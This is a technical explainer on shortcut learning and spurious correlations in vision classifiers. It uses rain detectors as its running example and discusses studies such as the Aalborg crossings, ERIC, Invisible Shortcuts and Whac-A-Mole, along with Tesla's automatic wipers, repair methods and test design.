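With *α* = 0.80 and *β* = 0.05, a true difference of 40 points would appear as 30. The formula assumes that the error rates are the same in the top-ranked images as in the rest. This assumption would fail if the captioner tends to label dark roads as wet and the rain detector ranks dark pictures highly. "Wet road" would then seem over-represented even if the detector did not respond to wetness. SPELUNKA will also miss anything that captions rarely mention, such as a smear on the lens. It finds associations but doesn't show what causes them, so the engineer still has to film headlight glare on a dry road and test the detector on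 the footage.

### The variant approach

Rainfall researchers have another way to check an explanation, which is to change the prediction task and see whether the explanation changes as it should. Tesch, Kollet and Garcke (2021), in *Variant Approach for Identifying Spurious Relations That Deep Learning Models Learn*, trained models to predict whether more than 1 mm of rain would fall on a small patch of Europe in the next three hours. The input was a set of maps, 60 by 60 pixels, showing the height at which air pressure reaches certain values. They made a heat map of which pixels mattered on average, then trained new copies of each model on three kinds of modified task:

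- the same task with a random 70% of the training data, repeated ten times
- the same task with a larger input map, 80 by 80 pixels
- the same task at eight nearby patches, with the input map moved to match.

The weather works in the same way in all three, so a pixel's importance should stay about the same. For each pixel they compared its importance in the original map, *d*, with its importance in the new one, *d*′:

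distance = |*d* − *d*′| / (|*d*| + |*d*′| + 0.001).

They marked a pixel as probably spurious if the distance exceeded 0.5. For example, a pixel whose importance fell from 0.40 to 0.10 would have a distance of about 0.6, so they would mark it as probably spurious.

Tesch and colleagues found that a small neural network gave high importance to pixels along the edge of the map. These pixels passed the usual check, resampling the data, but failed when the team enlarged the map, which suggests that the network was responding to the edge and not to the weather there. A deeper network produced a chequerboard pattern of importance that also failed only with the larger map. For a simpler statistical model, nearly every pixel failed when the team moved the patch. Resampling alone was therefore not enough.

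The same comparison on a road camera would mean retraining the detector with a wider view, or on a neighbouring street, and checking whether the road, air and sky remain as important. This could expose reliance on one building or on the edge of the frame. But if rain and wet ground occur together on both streets, both detectors can learn wetness, and their heat maps will match. Tesch and colleagues note more generally that a stable explanation may still be spurious. To expose reliance on wetness, one of the tasks has to separate rain from wet ground, for example by including a street where sprinklers often wet the road and those images are correctly labelled "no rain".

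The cut-off also needs care. In a second task, predicting river levels, the method wrongly flagged unimportant pixels because a change from 0.04 to 0.01 is small in absolute terms but gives a distance of nearly 0.6. Comparing those maps by eye worked better.

### What a feature means

Suppose all these checks lead to a single feature. It is active in rain and under sprinklers, and removing it stops the detector from reporting rain in either case. It could be a rain feature that is wrongly active under sprinklers, or a "rain or sprinkler" feature that is correctly active in both cases.

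Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, a name associated with Jerry Fodor. In a standard example, someone looks out of a window at night, sees a cow and takes it for a horse. On one simple theory, a mental state represents whatever it carries information about. The state that the cow triggered would then mean "horse, or cow at night", and the person would have made no mistake. The theory can't account for error, because it includes the cause of every apparent mistake in the meaning.

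The online dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* applies the problem to neural networks. It argues that a search for a feature that is active only when a horse is present may miss the network's real horse feature, because that feature is sometimes active when no horse is present. An engineer looking for a feature that is active only in rain could reject the right one for the same reason.

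The philosopher Ruth Millikan developed one reply, which defines a thing's function by its history. The function of a heart is to pump blood, because pumping helped our ancestors survive. The thumping noise did not help them, so it is not part of the function. A heart that stops still has the function of pumping but fails to perform it. Similarly, if training shaped a feature because it indicated rain, the feature means "rain", and its response to a sprinkler is a malfunction.

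This makes the rain detector's meaning depend on its training data. If the data included sprinkler scenes labelled "no rain", training penalised the response to sprinklers, so it is reasonable to call that response an error. If the labels came from a gauge that a sprinkler could reach, training rewarded the response, and "rain or sprinkler" is the better description. If the data contained no sprinklers, the training history may not determine whether the detector means "rain" or "falling water", since both fit the labels equally well. Auditing the labels can show which case applies.

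*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that language models have trouble meeting this theory's requirements. It concludes that their features represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects those features towards the beliefs people express in text and annotations. By a similar argument, a rain detector's feature would represent what annotators called rain, including any drying roads they mislabelled.

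**The predictions a feature supports.** A commenter on the dialogue proposes looking at what the observer goes on to predict, instead of appealing to history. People can be wrong about whether a light in the sky is a star or a comet, the commenter argues, even though the difference never mattered to anyone's survival. On this view, someone who confidently expects to see a horse when a torch lights up the field, and sees a cow, was wrong. Someone who thought brown fur and black-and-white patches were equally likely had a state that meant something like "horse or cow".

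This reply suggests an experiment, provided that the detector is part of a system that predicts more than "rain" or "no rain". Suppose the system also forecasts whether the pavement across the street will be wet in ten minutes. The engineer activates the feature artificially in a dry scene and checks the forecast. If the system predicts wet ground on both sides of the street, it is treating the feature as a sign of rain, and the feature is wrong whenever a sprinkler activates it. If the system predicts water on only one lawn, or gives both outcomes similar odds, "rain or sprinkler" is a better description of the feature.

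**Function from deployment.** *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract, proposes that a component's function depends on how the system is used now. A system's function is whatever people design, deploy or use it to do, and a component's function is whatever it does that contributes to that, even if nobody knows about the component. For example, the Romans used a concrete that lasts unusually well in seawater because its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fracture. They didn't know about these structures, but according to the abstract, forming them was still the minerals' function.

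By this account, the same feature could be wrong in a weather station and right in a wiper control, with no change to the network. This fits how engineers already judge the two devices. However, the feature's own contribution is less clear. If it helps a weather station report rain by indicating wetness, its function might be to indicate wetness. The feature would then be correct under a sprinkler, and the error would be in the later layers that turn "wet" into "rain".

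Interventions can help with this last question by showing whether the feature tracks wetness, falling drops or both, and how later layers use it. They can also show whether a repair has changed the feature or only its weight in the answer. But two engineers who agree on all of those results and on the full training history could still disagree about whether history, prediction or use determines what the feature means, and no test scene would settle that. Their disagreement makes little difference to the repair, as long as their notes record the conditions in which the feature is active instead of just calling it "the rain feature".

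## Testing at new sites and after false alarms in service

A good score at one camera is weak evidence that a rain detector will work at another. Haurum and colleagues trained a detector at one traffic crossing in Aalborg, Denmark, and tested it at a second crossing, where it failed in two ways depending on the background behind the rain.

### The Aalborg crossings

The study used 215 hours of video. The first crossing, filmed in 2018, supplied about 88 hours for training and another 21 for checking the result. The second, filmed in 2013, supplied 107 hours. Aalborg University's *AAU Visual Rain Dataset (VIRADA)*, the public page for the data, lists all the video from the second crossing as test data. Haurum and colleagues cropped the video to areas with little movement to keep most traffic and pedestrians out of view. At the second crossing they made two crops, one of asphalt and one of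 a brick building. The labels came from a laser disdrometer 1,230 m from the first crossing and 970 m from the second.

The detector was a convolutional network that other researchers designed to recognise actions in video. It takes 16 frames at a time, so it can use the movement of the drops as well as the look of each frame. The table gives its results, with the first two columns calculated from the published counts.

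| Video | Rain detected | False alarm rate | Accuracy | Matthews coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First crossing, training video | 94% | 0.8% | 98% | 0.94 |
| First crossing, held-out video | 53% | 3.4% | 87% | 0.58 |
| Second crossing, brick | 71% | 32% | 68% | 0.22 |
| Second crossing, asphalt | 0% | 0% | 91% | 0 |

The network missed nearly half of the rain in new video, even at the crossing where it was trained. It detected more of the rain against brick at the second crossing, but it also reported rain in a third of the dry sequences. Rain was uncommon there, so only 17% of its rain reports were correct. It never reported rain against asphalt, yet its accuracy was 91%, higher than against brick, because the weather was dry 91% of the time.

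The network may have had some information about rain against asphalt even though it scored zero there. Its output might have risen in rain without reaching the threshold, and an ROC curve would show whether it did. But when Haurum and colleagues used only a small square at the centre of the asphalt crop, the network reported rain in 3.7% of dry sequences and 0.2% of rainy ones. This is worse than guessing, and makes it less likely that the network had such information.

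The cause of the drop between the crossings is hard to identify because the second crossing had an older camera, a lower resolution, 25 frames per second instead of 30, and less rain. The brick and asphalt crops make a fairer comparison because they share the same camera, hours and labels. The difference between them must come from the surface, the shape of the crop or whatever moved across it. Mounting both cameras side by side at both crossings and comparing the four combinations could separate the effect of the site from that of the camera. None of these comparisons would show whether the network relied on wetness, and the study did not test sprinklers.

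The choice of gauge also affects a detector's measured accuracy. Haurum and colleagues had records from a tipping-bucket gauge too, but did not use them for scoring. At the first crossing, the laser recorded rain during 19.7% of the training video and the bucket during 18.0%. At the second crossing, the laser recorded rain 8.7% of the time and the bucket only 1.7%. The bucket was 1.8 km away and needed 0.2 mm of rain to tip, so it could have missed light or local showers. If the bucket had been the reference there, a detector that never reported rain would have been 98% accurate.

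The second crossing supplied more than a million test sequences, but it is only one new site. The results are good evidence that this network can fail at a new site, but one site is too few to estimate reliably how often it would.

### The same network at five doorbells

Liu, Haroon and colleagues (2024), in *ERIC*, later used the Aalborg team's code to train the network on their own video. They filmed 750 hours, 150 of them rainy, with doorbell and surveillance cameras at five sites, and put a rain gauge next to each camera. The network's accuracy ranged from 70% to 86%. On windy, sunny days, moving leaves could cause false detections of rain, apparently because they flicker much as falling drops do.

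Liu and colleagues also built two detectors. One uses changes in brightness between neighbouring frames and the sound of drops, and people walking past could trigger it. The other is a ResNet-18 that classifies single frames, and walkers did not trigger it. Liu and colleagues suspect that it relies on haze, wet ground, a cloudy sky and a darker background. If they are right, relying on these cues kept it from reacting to walkers but could make it report rain when the cues appear without rain. Its average accuracy of 86.8%, compared with 79.0% for the Aalborg network, would not reveal this problem.

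One apparent error shows why false alarms need checking by eye. The single-frame detector kept reporting rain after the gauge had stopped recording a shower, as a wetness detector would on drying ground, but the video showed a drizzle too light to tip the gauge's bucket. In another clip, the same detector reported rain from the start of a shower, while the ground was still dry. Wet ground can't explain that report, and Liu and colleagues think darker clouds probably explain it.

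The purpose of the system makes the missing sprinkler test more serious here than in Aalborg, because ERIC controls a lawn's irrigation. It calculates the water the lawn needs as

irrigation = water lost to evaporation and plants − rainfall.

Suppose a lawn loses 30 mm of water in a dry week and the sprinklers replace it. If the camera counts 10 mm of the sprinkler water as rain, the system will supply only 20 mm the following week. The controller could ignore the camera while its own valves are open, but it has no record of when a neighbour's sprinkler is running. Liu and colleagues report no test of either case. They kept video only from days with rain to save storage, so the footage has few of the long dry spells when people water most.

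They also divided the video by date, training on earlier months and testing on later ones. This is stricter than a random split, but it tests new weather only at familiar sites. Before relying on a detector at a new site, the engineer should run it there for a few weeks without acting on its reports, with a temporary rain gauge beside the camera, and keep the video from dry days.

### Traces that a camera leaves in its pictures

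A new site often comes with a new camera, and each camera leaves its own faint traces in the pixels. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied traces of JPEG compression, resizing, sharpening and camera settings. People can rarely see these traces, but a network can use them if they correlate with the labels. In one large web collection, for example, pictures with captions about football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

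Their main experiment strengthened such a link on purpose:

1. They defined 22 compression settings and assigned one at random to each class in ImageNet.
2. They recompressed every training image. With probability *p* an image got the setting of its class, and otherwise it got a random one.
3. They trained a ResNet-50 on each version of the data, with *p* running from 0 to 100%.
4. They tested each network on the original test images, and on test images compressed by the same rule as its training set.

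As the link grew strong, accuracy fell on the original images and rose on the matching images. Anyone who tested only on matching images would have thought the network was improving. The networks also became better at identifying a camera's make and whether an image had been resized, although nobody had linked either property to the classes.

In a rain dataset the link can be strong without any such manipulation. Stojnić and colleagues measure it with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1. For two cameras and two labels, V has the same formula as the Matthews coefficient, with the sign dropped. In the earlier invented set of 5,000 frames, camera A supplied all 1,000 frames of rain and 2,000 of the 4,000 without rain, so

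V = (1,000 × 2,000 − 2,000 × 0) / √(3,000 × 2,000 × 1,000 × 4,000) ≈ 0.41.

The natural link between compression and class in ImageNet is only 0.047. ImageNet has a thousand classes, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the link can clearly be much stronger in a collection from a few cameras.

A single camera can create a similar cue. Under dark clouds it may lengthen the exposure or raise its sensitivity, which adds blur or grain. A classifier could then learn to treat grain as a sign of rain. Filming a dry street through a dark filter would test for this. To test for compression traces, the engineer can convert the familiar test video to the new camera's resolution, frame rate and compression, then score it again. If the Matthews coefficient falls from 0.58 to 0.25 on the converted video, much of any similar loss at the new site probably comes from the format.

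Stojnić and colleagues reduced the sensitivity by randomly changing colours, blurring images and turning some grey during training. With these changes, a ResNet-50's accuracy on sketches of the ImageNet classes rose from 26.4% to 30.0%. Blurring is risky for a rain detector, however, because it can also remove rain streaks, which are fine detail. Anyone who tries it should check afterwards that the detector can still find light rain.

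### When familiar accuracy predicts new accuracy

Across many settings, models that do better on familiar data usually do better on new data too, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that this pattern can break down or even reverse when some labels are wrong and the data contain many nuisance features, which are unrelated to the task. They proved a lower bound on the error at new sites for a simple linear classifier and observed the effect in artificial and real data.

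Rain footage can easily combine wrong labels from a distant gauge with details particular to a street, such as buildings, shadows and parked cars. The reversal could arise, for example, if a classifier fits a wrong label by memorising one of these details. This may even raise its score on held-out video from the same street and gauge, but the detail won't help it detect rain elsewhere.

Shortcuts can change how classifiers rank even when every label is right. The next table compares three classifiers from the earlier 10,000-frame example on two invented streets. On both, it rains 20% of the time and sprinklers have wet the road in half of the dry-weather frames. The sprinklers have stopped on the first street but are still running in view of the camera on the second.

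| Classifier reports rain when it detects | Familiar camera | Sprinklers stopped | Sprinklers running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling drops (read correctly 95% of the time) | 95% | 95% | 59% |
| Wet ground | 96% | 59% | 59% |
| Both | 98% | 96% | 60% |

The classifier with the highest familiar accuracy is also the best on the first street, but the wet-ground classifier has a higher familiar accuracy than the falling-drops classifier, and choosing between those two on that basis would be a bad mistake. On the second street the choice hardly matters, because all three fail. Familiar accuracy is a reasonable guide only while the cues keep roughly the same relation to rain, and sprinklers change that relation.

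A small reversal of this kind happened in the Aalborg tests. On held-out video from the first crossing, averaging over the whole crop gave a Matthews coefficient of 0.58, compared with 0.42 for the central square. Against brick at the second crossing, the central square did slightly better, at 0.24 compared with 0.22. Haurum and colleagues suspect that it avoided some of the pedestrians walking past. The difference at the second crossing is too small to rely on, but it is a reason to compare candidate detectors at several new sites before choosing one.

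### Tesla's wipers, 2018 to 2026

Customers have used Tesla's automatic wipers at far more new sites, since every road they drive on counts as one. The public record covers eight years but consists almost entirely of company statements and owners' complaints.

Tesla began using its driving cameras in place of a dedicated rain sensor in 2018. Andrej Karpathy, then its director of AI, spoke that year at the TRAIN AI conference (CleanTechnica, *Tesla Director Of AI Discusses Programming A Neural Net For Autopilot (Video)*, 2018). *Why Are Tesla's Automatic Wipers Such Garbage?* (Levin, 2024) reports him saying that the network had at first classified tunnels and smudges on the windscreen as rain, and that the team responded by laboriously labelling examples of what is and isn't rain. Karpathy said in the talk that the system now "mostly works".

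In 2019 Tesla released a new network, which its chief executive Elon Musk had called "Deep Rain". According to Tesla's release notes, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla releases auto wiper update trained by new deep neural net*, the company trained it on over a million images to detect drops on the windscreen "and additional weather cues". The notes don't include a list of these cues, but a grey sky would be an obvious candidate. It would help the network on most rainy days but mislead it on dull dry ones.

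According to the same notes, Tesla would use drivers' manual changes of wiper speed to train later versions. This would provide hard negatives with little labeling effort, because a driver who stops the wipers on a dry day labels the scene at the moment of the mistake. But the label records whether the driver wanted the wipers to run, which is the right target for controlling wipers but not for recording weather. Some false alarms also go unlabeled because drivers put up with a few dry wipes, and drivers who start the wipers to clear dust can cause a dry scene to be labeled as rain.

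Owners kept complaining. Levin describes wipers that ran fast in sunshine and barely moved in a downpour, and says owners blamed smudges and street lights. In May 2023 Musk apologised and said that the network would soon use several cameras instead of one. Electrek's *Tesla is updating its notoriously bad auto wipers ‘soon’*, from early 2024, said Deep Rain had "only barely improved the situation" and reported that its writer's wipers had started for no reason the week before. Chris Fox, an engineer at the consultancy Munro & Associates, told Levin he guessed that cameras set up to watch the road may not reliably detect drops on the glass. He estimated that an ordinary rain sensor costs ten dollars or less.

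None of these accounts includes a measured false alarm rate, before or after any update. Complaints show that the failures happen, but not how often, because nobody knows how many dry drives passed without trouble. A useful comparison would run the same cars on the old and new software and measure both the number of wipes per 1,000 km driven with dry glass and the share of rainy minutes in which the wipers failed to start.

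**Friction as a second signal.** In April 2026 the Tesla engineer Yun-Ta Tsai said that a further update was running across the whole fleet, according to Tesla North's *Tesla “Solves” Auto Wipers* (2026). This too is a company statement without measurements. The update estimates how hard the blade rubs against the glass, using a method set out in a patent application, *Wiper Friction Estimation for Autowiper Performance Improvement* (2026). The method is an energy balance:

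*P*_friction = *P*_electric − *P*_motor − *P*_linkage − *P*_air − d*E*/d*t*.

*P*_electric is the power supplied to the motor. The next three terms are the losses in the motor, in the linkage and to air resistance, and *E* is the energy of the moving blade. Suppose the motor draws 40 W, of which 15 W is lost in the motor, 3 W in the linkage and 2 W to air resistance. If the blade moves at a steady speed, the remaining 20 W goes into friction. Water lubricates the glass, and according to the application, friction can differ by a factor of more than three between dry and other conditions, so on wet glass friction might take about 7 W. The system makes this calculation only in the middle of the sweep, where the blade moves fast and its speed changes little.

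The car can infer from high wiper friction that the windscreen is dry and that the camera has probably made a mistake. But friction can be measured only once the blade moves, so the method can't prevent the first dry wipe or detect rain that the camera misses while the wipers are parked. It also can't distinguish rain from a sprinkler, because both wet the glass, though this matters only to someone hoping to use the cars as moving rain gauges.

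An invented example shows how much a second sensor can help. Suppose the friction reading is right for 95% of wipes on wet glass and 95% on dry glass, and the wipers keep running only if the camera and the friction reading agree.

| Condition | Camera alone | Camera and friction agree |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 95% | 90% |
| Dry glass in low sun | 10% | 0.5% |
| Sprinkler | 60% | 57% |

The false alarms in low sun almost disappear, those under sprinklers barely change, and the system misses twice as much rain as before. The calculation also assumes that the two sensors make errors independently. A greasy smear could violate that assumption by causing a camera error and lubricating the blade at the same time. A second sensor helps only with confounds that affect it differently from the first. For a weather record, the second check could be a camera with a long view or a comparison with neighbouring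 gauges.

### Repairing a detector and testing it again

When the classifier raises a false alarm in service, the engineer should save the clip, along with several minutes of video before and after it, and look for the cause. Recreating the scene as a matched pair, for example with headlights on and off, will show whether the suspected cause is right.

A false alarm produces an alert that someone can check, but missed rain can only be found by reviewing frames where the detector stayed silent. In the earlier example of the dry suburb, the detector was silent in 9,511 of 10,000 frames. If someone reviews 300 of these silent frames at random and finds no rain, the upper limit on the share of rain among them is about 1%, or 95 frames. Only 100 of the 10,000 frames show rain, so the review can't rule out that the detector missed most of it. Reviewing silent frames from hours when a nearby gauge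 recorded rain would be far more efficient.

When a garden sprinkler causes a false alarm, the most direct repair is to add similar scenes, labelled "no rain", to the training data and train again. These scenes are called hard negatives. Each garden that supplies them should also supply scenes of real rain, so that the classifier doesn't learn to treat the garden itself as a sign of no rain. The retest should include rain scenes too, because a classifier can stop mistaking sprinklers for rain simply by becoming less likely to report rain at all. Later training on ordinary footage may undo the repair, so the sprinkler test has to be repeated after every update.

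*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that answer questions about pictures. One version of its method sorts images into four groups, by whether the object is present and whether its usual background is. It trains the model to keep its answers when the object appears without the background, and to give up the answer "yes" when the background appears alone. The penalty has two parts:

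total = penalty on the answers to keep + *λ* × penalty on the answers to unlearn,

where *λ* sets how hard the training pushes towards forgetting. The other two groups stay out of the training and serve for evaluation. For rain, the model would train on showers over dry ground and on wet ground without rain. The test would then include rain on wet ground, which is the most common kind of rain and the kind that a model taught to distrust wet ground might start to miss. The study reports fewer errors of this type in several models, though none of its tests concerned rain.

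**Reweighting groups.** Another repair gives rare combinations more influence in training without collecting anything new. To make the four groups in the example of 10,000 frames count equally, each frame gets the weight 2,500 divided by the size of its group:

| Group | Frames | Weight per frame |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, wet ground | 1,900 | 1.3 |
| No rain, wet ground | 300 | 8.3 |
| Rain, dry ground | 100 | 25 |
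| No rain, dry ground | 7,700 | 0.32 |

The rule "wet means rain" is right on 96% of the frames but scores only 50% under these weights, so training no longer favours it. The weights also magnify labelling errors. If a badly timed gauge reading put ten dry frames into the rain-on-dry-ground group, each would count 25 times, so someone should check all 100 frames in that group before using the weights.

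Reweighting also requires a group label for every frame. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer, 2026) compared repair methods under limited data and very uneven groups, and found that this requirement often makes them impractical, because labelling by hand is often too much work and automatic tools struggle when the groups are very uneven. Methods that use explanations of the model's decisions generally did better than those that don't. Labelling is fairly easy for a rain detector by comparison, because people can see whether the ground is wet.

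A better score after reweighting may not carry over to new sites. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites growing evidence that gains from reweighting and similar methods do not necessarily hold under a real distribution shift. The engineer should therefore run the old and new versions of the classifier on the same scenes from new sites and compare the results pair by pair, as with the sprinkler switched on and off. The same applies to a repair that retrains only the last layer.

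### Repairs that strengthen another shortcut

A classifier that can no longer rely on wet ground may rely on the grey sky instead. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) names this problem after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. Earlier tests such as Waterbirds can't reveal the problem because they contain only one planted shortcut. The paper introduces UrbanCars, a dataset with two shortcuts, in which the task is to classify the body type of the car in each picture. In training, 95% of the cars have a background that matches their type, and independently 95% stand beside a matching object, such as a fire hydrant for a city car or a cow for a country one.

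Both cues match in 90.25% of the pictures, exactly one is wrong in 9.5%, and both are wrong in 0.25%. Worst-group accuracy is usually the accuracy on that last group, and Li and colleagues argue that this figure can't show which shortcut a repair has affected. They measure how far accuracy falls when only the background is wrong, when only the object is wrong, and when both are. An invented rain detector can illustrate the problem with the same proportions, where a cue "misleads" if, for example, the ground is wet without rain or the sky is bright during a shower.

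| Scenes | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Ground and sky both fit the label | 98% | 97% |
| Only the ground misleads | 55% | 90% |
| Only the sky misleads | 90% | 68% |
| Both mislead | 30% | 45% |
| Average at the training proportions | 95.4% | 95.2% |

After the repair, the classifier does much worse on sunshowers and on dull dry days, but only the third row shows this. The average hardly changes and worst-group accuracy rises from 30% to 45%, so those two measures alone would suggest that the repair had worked and done almost no harm.

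Li and colleagues also found a shortcut that nobody had planted. Many of ImageNet's training photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, and networks had learned to use it. Adding a similar watermark to the test images cut a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Every model they tested lost accuracy, including those trained on billions of images, and the average loss was 10.7 points.

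One of their comparisons shows how a fix for one shortcut can affect another. Repainting the training images in different styles is meant to keep a network from relying on texture. The watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 40 points for an ordinary ResNet-50 and by 52 points for one trained on repainted images. Repainting therefore increased reliance on the watermark by that measure, but the watermark's harm across all classes fell from 26.7 points to 17.3. Li and colleagues conclude from their wider tests that many methods designed to combat shortcuts reduce reliance on one while increasing reliance on another. Their own remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, alters each known shortcut in the training images. It doesn't need a label for every image, but someone has to know which kinds of shortcut to expect.

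Later results are more mixed. *MiMu* (2025) trained image classifiers with a background cue, a watermark cue or both. The classifiers relied heavily on the background and only a little on the watermark. Those trained with both cues performed better than those trained with the background cue alone, but worse than those trained with the watermark alone, because they relied less on the background when the watermark was also present.

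Stojnić and colleagues report nearly the opposite of the Whac-A-Mole problem. When they added a layer that made JPEG settings harder to read from a model's features, the model also became less sensitive to resizing and camera type. They suggest that models pick up a broad family of low-level traces, so a repair aimed at one also affects the others. This need not conflict with the findings about watermarks and textures, which are much less alike than those traces. If the same holds for rain, a repair for wet asphalt might also reduce the classifier's reliance on wet paving, which looks similar, but increase its reliance on the sky or headlights. The retest should cover both cues similar to the repaired one and unrelated ones.

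### Confounds kept for the final test

Each round of repair and retesting makes the test scenes a little less informative, even if none of them is used for training. Suppose an engineer tries 20 versions of a detector on the same 50 sprinkler scenes, and every version has a true false alarm rate of 20%. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one version scores 10% or lower is about 63%. Versions of one detector tend to make the same mistakes, so the real chance would be lower, but the engineer will still tend to pick a version whose score was lucky.

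Fresh scenes from new gardens deal with the luck. They don't show whether the detector can cope with a confound that nobody trained it on, and customers will keep supplying those, as Tesla's tunnels and street lights did. It therefore makes sense to hold back whole kinds of confound as well as whole sites. One possible division is:

| Stage | Confounds | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Training and repair | Lawn sprinklers, drying roads | 1 to 20 |
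| Choosing a version and a threshold | The same, plus dew | 21 to 30 |
| Final test | The same, plus road spray, a street-washing lorry and headlight glare | 31 to 50 |

If the detector correctly rejects sprinklers at the final sites but mistakes the street-washing lorry's spray for rain, it has probably learned what sprinklers look like without learning what distinguishes rain. The final test should also include real rain at every site, or a detector that just reports rain less often will pass.

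The engineer can run this final test only once. If the detector fails on headlight glare and the team fixes it, headlight glare becomes a known confound, and the next final test needs a new one, perhaps a burst water main or a window cleaner. Similarly, a public dataset no longer tests a detector on unfamiliar conditions once developers have tuned the detector on it. Data from Aalborg's second crossing has been available to every developer since 2019, and if someone tunes a detector until it works there, that crossing becomes, in effect, a third familiar background.
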